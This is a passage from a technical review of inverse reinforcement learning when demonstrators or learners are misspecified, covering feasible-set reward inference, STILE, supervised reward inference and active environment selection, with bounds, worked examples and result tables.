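The last column compares the average of Ann and Ben with a person who always chooses wrongly. The limits rule out the reward that counts only the first choice, because Ben would fall too far short. They do not rule out the swapped reward or the constant one, even though the data include each right option.

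Kim and colleagues deal with this ambiguity by choosing the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a baseline policy known to be much worse. In the example, the true reward is the only one that satisfies both limits and gives the maximum advantage of 0.25. The method relies on knowing that the baseline is bad, which is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed a learner needs. A poorly chosen baseline may not help. One that chose at random would match the average behaviour of Ann and Ben, so every reward would give an advantage of zero.

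Their theorems assume that the declared limits never exclude a reward in the target set, which contains rewards that make the ideal policy optimal. The theorems bound the *gap*, the largest shortfall that an ideal demonstrator could have under any reward still in the set. One bound is

gap ≤ min (‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε)

The minimum runs over weighted averages of the demonstrators. The term d is the share of time they spend on each state and action, with later steps discounted, and d\* is the same quantity for the ideal demonstrator. The term ε is the average declared limit. The bound is useful if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves nearly ideally and has a low average limit.

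Another theorem needs no near-ideal demonstrator. A reward is bad here if the ideal demonstrator would fall short by more than δ under it. For each bad reward, the theorem requires a person in the recording who meets two conditions. Under a reward that makes the ideal demonstrator optimal, the person's shortfall must already be within δ of the declared limit. As the reward changes from that one to the bad one, the person must fall further behind the ideal demonstrator. The person's shortfall then exceeds the limit under the bad reward. If such a person exists for every bad reward, the gap is at most δ. Ann and Ben do not meet the second condition for the swapped reward, because their earnings catch up with the always-right person's and then exceed them as the reward changes towards it.

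Adding demonstrators can never enlarge the set. The set is certain to shrink if a new demonstrator spends a share α of the time on state-action pairs that nobody has visited before, and the declared limit is below α divided by the number of pairs already visited. With 50 visited pairs and α = 0.2, the limit must be below 0.004 to guarantee this. The condition is strict, but the set can also shrink when it isn't met.

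### Experiments with imperfect demonstrators

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew about some of the portals and took the best route given what it knew. They compared the method with a maximum-entropy learner with β = 1, giving both 100 trajectories from each demonstrator. The results below give the ideal demonstrator's average shortfall under the learned reward over 20 random maps.

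| Demonstrators' knowledge | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The k-th person knows k portals | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| The k-th person knows k portals | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each person knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each person knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The feasible-set method did much better even when everyone knew only one portal. The maximum-entropy learner fitted the average behaviour, which did not get closer to ideal as more people were added. But a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure. The search for an advantage over the baseline rules out rewards that are exactly constant, but the measure alone does not show how useful the learned reward would be for training a policy.

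Kim and colleagues' language-model experiment uses a better measure for this purpose. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and called the other four incorrectly. Kim and colleagues trained the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B to score responses, and measured how often it scored a correct response higher than one with at most one mistake. A constant reward would give 50%. Their method averaged 70.2%, rising from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five, while maximum entropy averaged 32.3%. The comparison supports the claim that combining limits can recover knowledge that no single demonstrator has. But the demonstrators were artificial, and their mistakes followed a simple pattern.

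In practice, an analyst rarely knows the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints. An analyst cannot detect inconsistent limits by checking whether any reward satisfies them, because a constant reward always does.

### When the learner cannot copy the expert

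Misfit can also come from limits on what the learner can do. A humanoid robot has different joints from the person it imitates, and a self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures that human drivers respond to at a junction. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem, in which the expert's policy lies outside the learner's policy class, the set of policies that the learner can carry out. The resulting error remains even with unlimited demonstrations and perfect optimisation.

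They first show how much a learner can achieve if it knows the transition function. Their algorithm STILE considers a finite list of policies and picks the one whose states and actions are distributed most like those in the recording. With high probability, its loss compared with the expert is at most

3/(1 − γ) × min ‖d_π − d_E‖₁ + sampling error

The minimum is the distance between the expert's distribution and the closest one that any listed policy can produce, on a scale from 0 to 2. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded state-action pairs, but the term containing this distance doesn't depend on N. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1, that term is 3, while the largest possible loss is 10 because rewards lie between 0 and 1. At any discount factor, the bound becomes uninformative once the distance reaches one third.

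The bound holds even without the right reward features. Two policies with nearly the same distribution of states and actions get nearly the same reward under any reward function with values between 0 and 1, provided the state contains whatever the reward depends on. A kitchen robot whose state included the person's position could therefore keep the cup away from her body by copying the high arc, even without a feature for closeness to her. Copying would not determine what the robot should do if she moved to the other side of the table.

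STILE is statistically efficient, but it is not designed to run quickly. Practical algorithms alternate between finding a reward that distinguishes the expert from the learner and training the learner on that reward. They save time by starting the learner from states in the expert's recording, so it doesn't have to discover them itself. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that starting there can waste effort when the learner can't copy the expert. For example, a humanoid may learn to finish a backflip from halfway through without being able to get halfway. A robot may bring a peg close to a hole but lack the sense of touch needed to insert it.

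They therefore add starting states from other data, such as the robot's own play or imperfect robot demonstrations. They prove that this helps when the added states cover those visited by the best policy the learner can carry out. In simulated control and locomotion tasks with several kinds of mismatch, data that better covered these states improved the results.

This approach needs much more than a recording, because the learner must be able to act in the environment or a simulator and restart from chosen states. The learner needs this interaction because, if it has to make some mistakes, it can't tell from the expert's successful runs which ones are worse. For example, a driver who never leaves the lane doesn't show whether drifting left is worse than drifting right.

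### Learning how behaviour reveals reward

If an analyst doubts the demonstrator model, they can learn to infer rewards from data instead. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of behaviour for which the reward is known, then trains a network to predict the reward from the behaviour. Ghosal and colleagues also used known rewards, but they used them to fit β in an assumed formula for how people choose, whereas supervised reward inference (SRI) doesn't assume any such formula.

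Each training task has some recorded behaviour and a set of states labelled with their rewards. One network, f, turns the behaviour into a short numerical description of the task. Another, g, uses that description to predict the reward of any state s. Training reduces the average of

(g(s, f(behaviour)) − true reward of s)²

The labelled states need not appear in the recorded behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues recommend choosing them to cover the states a robot will visit when it later optimises the reward. The behaviour also need not be an attempt at the task. Someone might point at an object instead of moving it, and the network could learn what pointing means.

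With enough data and under standard assumptions, the method matches the best possible inference from the available behaviour. The main condition is that new behaviour and rewards come from the same distribution as the training examples. Because the network is trained to minimise squared error, its best prediction is the average reward among people who behave in the observed way.

That average can settle an ambiguity that behaviour alone leaves open. Suppose people who make high arcs either want the cup away from their bodies or want it close to the table but have stiff shoulders. For the first group, let the arc be worth 0 and the other two paths −4 each. For the second group, let each path be worth minus its distance from the table.

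| Share protecting their bodies in training | Low path | Around the laptop | High arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −3.1 | −3.4 | −0.9 |
| 30% | −1.9 | −2.6 | −2.1 |

The robot copies the arc if 70% of the training examples came from people protecting their bodies, and takes the low path if only 30% did. Either choice is sensible for a population like the one it learned from. If the robot learned from the 30% population and then served the 70% population, it would carry the cup too close to most people, and nothing would indicate the mistake.

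Schwarzer and colleagues report nearly the highest possible performance on an existing benchmark for inferring rewards from imperfect behaviour. They also report that, on simulated robot tasks from Meta-World, SRI inferred rewards as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when the demonstrations were arbitrarily poor. Picking up and placing an object was harder because learning a good policy for it required an exceptionally accurate reward.

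The approach shifts the difficulty to collecting training data. People may behave differently when a researcher assigns them a goal than when they pursue their own, and when the goals are private, perhaps nobody knows the true reward. But an analyst with a fixed recording can gather this data without contacting the original demonstrator or exploring the environment.

### When the expert fits only a nearby reward

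A single environment often leaves part of the reward undetermined, as the slippery grid did. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this ambiguity by choosing the environments in which an expert demonstrates. Their learner first cycles through a fixed set of environments, then selects environments where demonstrations would provide the most information about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain.

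The theory assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert maximises this reward plus an entropy bonus of known strength. After n rounds, the learned policy's largest shortfall across the available environments is proportional to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. In experiments, the method learned equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives, which included imitation learning and an earlier method for designing environments.

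Villin and colleagues also allow the expert to depart from the assumed model, for example because the learner uses the wrong temperature. Their guarantees then include an additional error proportional to the expert's shortfall under the assumed objective. More demonstrations reduce the original 1/n term but do not reduce this additional error.

An example with two options shows that this error can actually occur and is not just a result of a loose bound. Suppose the options are worth 1 and 0. If the expert's inverse temperature were 1, as the learner assumes, she would choose the better option 73% of the time. Her actual inverse temperature is 2, so she chooses it 88% of the time. An expert with an inverse temperature of 1 would choose it that often if the reward difference were 2, so the learner infers a difference of 2 instead of 1.

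A policy trained on this reward also chooses the better option 88% of the time. It earns 1.246 under the assumed objective, including the entropy bonus, when the best possible is 1.313. The shortfall of 0.067 remains even with unlimited demonstrations, because more data only makes the estimate of the 88% more precise. The learned reward gives the wrong strength of preference but still ranks the options correctly, in line with Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β preserves the order of policies.

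Villin and colleagues use "irreducible bias" to mean a different error, in transfer to environments outside the available set. Choosing demonstrations well cannot remove that error if none of the available environments reveals the relevant part of the reward.

This method requires new demonstrations in chosen environments, so it cannot be run on fixed data. If the existing demonstrations already cover several environments, Lazzati and colleagues suggest looking for a reward whose noncompatibility is low in all of them. A wrong reward is less likely to meet this condition than to fit a single environment, although a constant reward would still meet it.

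### Measuring misfit or tolerating it

These three responses address different faults and need different kinds of access.

| Response | What is misspecified | Needed beyond the recording | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espinosa-Dice and colleagues | The learner's policy class | Known transitions, or a chance to act and restart from chosen states | A policy close to the best the learner can carry out |
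| Schwarzer and colleagues | The demonstrator model | Similar behaviour with known rewards | Reward inference without a formula for human choices |
| Villin and colleagues | The expert's temperature or optimality | New demonstrations in chosen environments | Transfer to other environments, with a bounded extra error |

Noncompatibility explicitly measures misfit for each reward. Its lowest value over a restricted set of rewards on the same scale can also indicate whether the hypothesis space is adequate. In the kitchen, this value was 1. A high value does not show whether a feature is missing or the person performed badly, and situational confidence has the same ambiguity.

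STILE's bound measures a different fault explicitly, by including the distance between the expert's behaviour and the closest policy available to the learner. The algorithm searches for that policy, so an analyst could estimate the distance from the recording and the known transitions. A large distance would mean that the learner can't copy the expert, but it wouldn't show whether a reward feature is missing.

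The remaining methods allow for misspecification but don't measure it. Kim and colleagues rely on declared limits for the demonstrators, and the extra error in Villin and colleagues' bound depends on a shortfall that can't be calculated without the expert's true reward. SRI gives a prediction for any behaviour, even behaviour unlike its training examples. Testing it on withheld tasks with known rewards would measure its error for similar people and goals. But the fixed recording has no reward labels, so we can't use them to check whether its demonstrator is one of those similar people.
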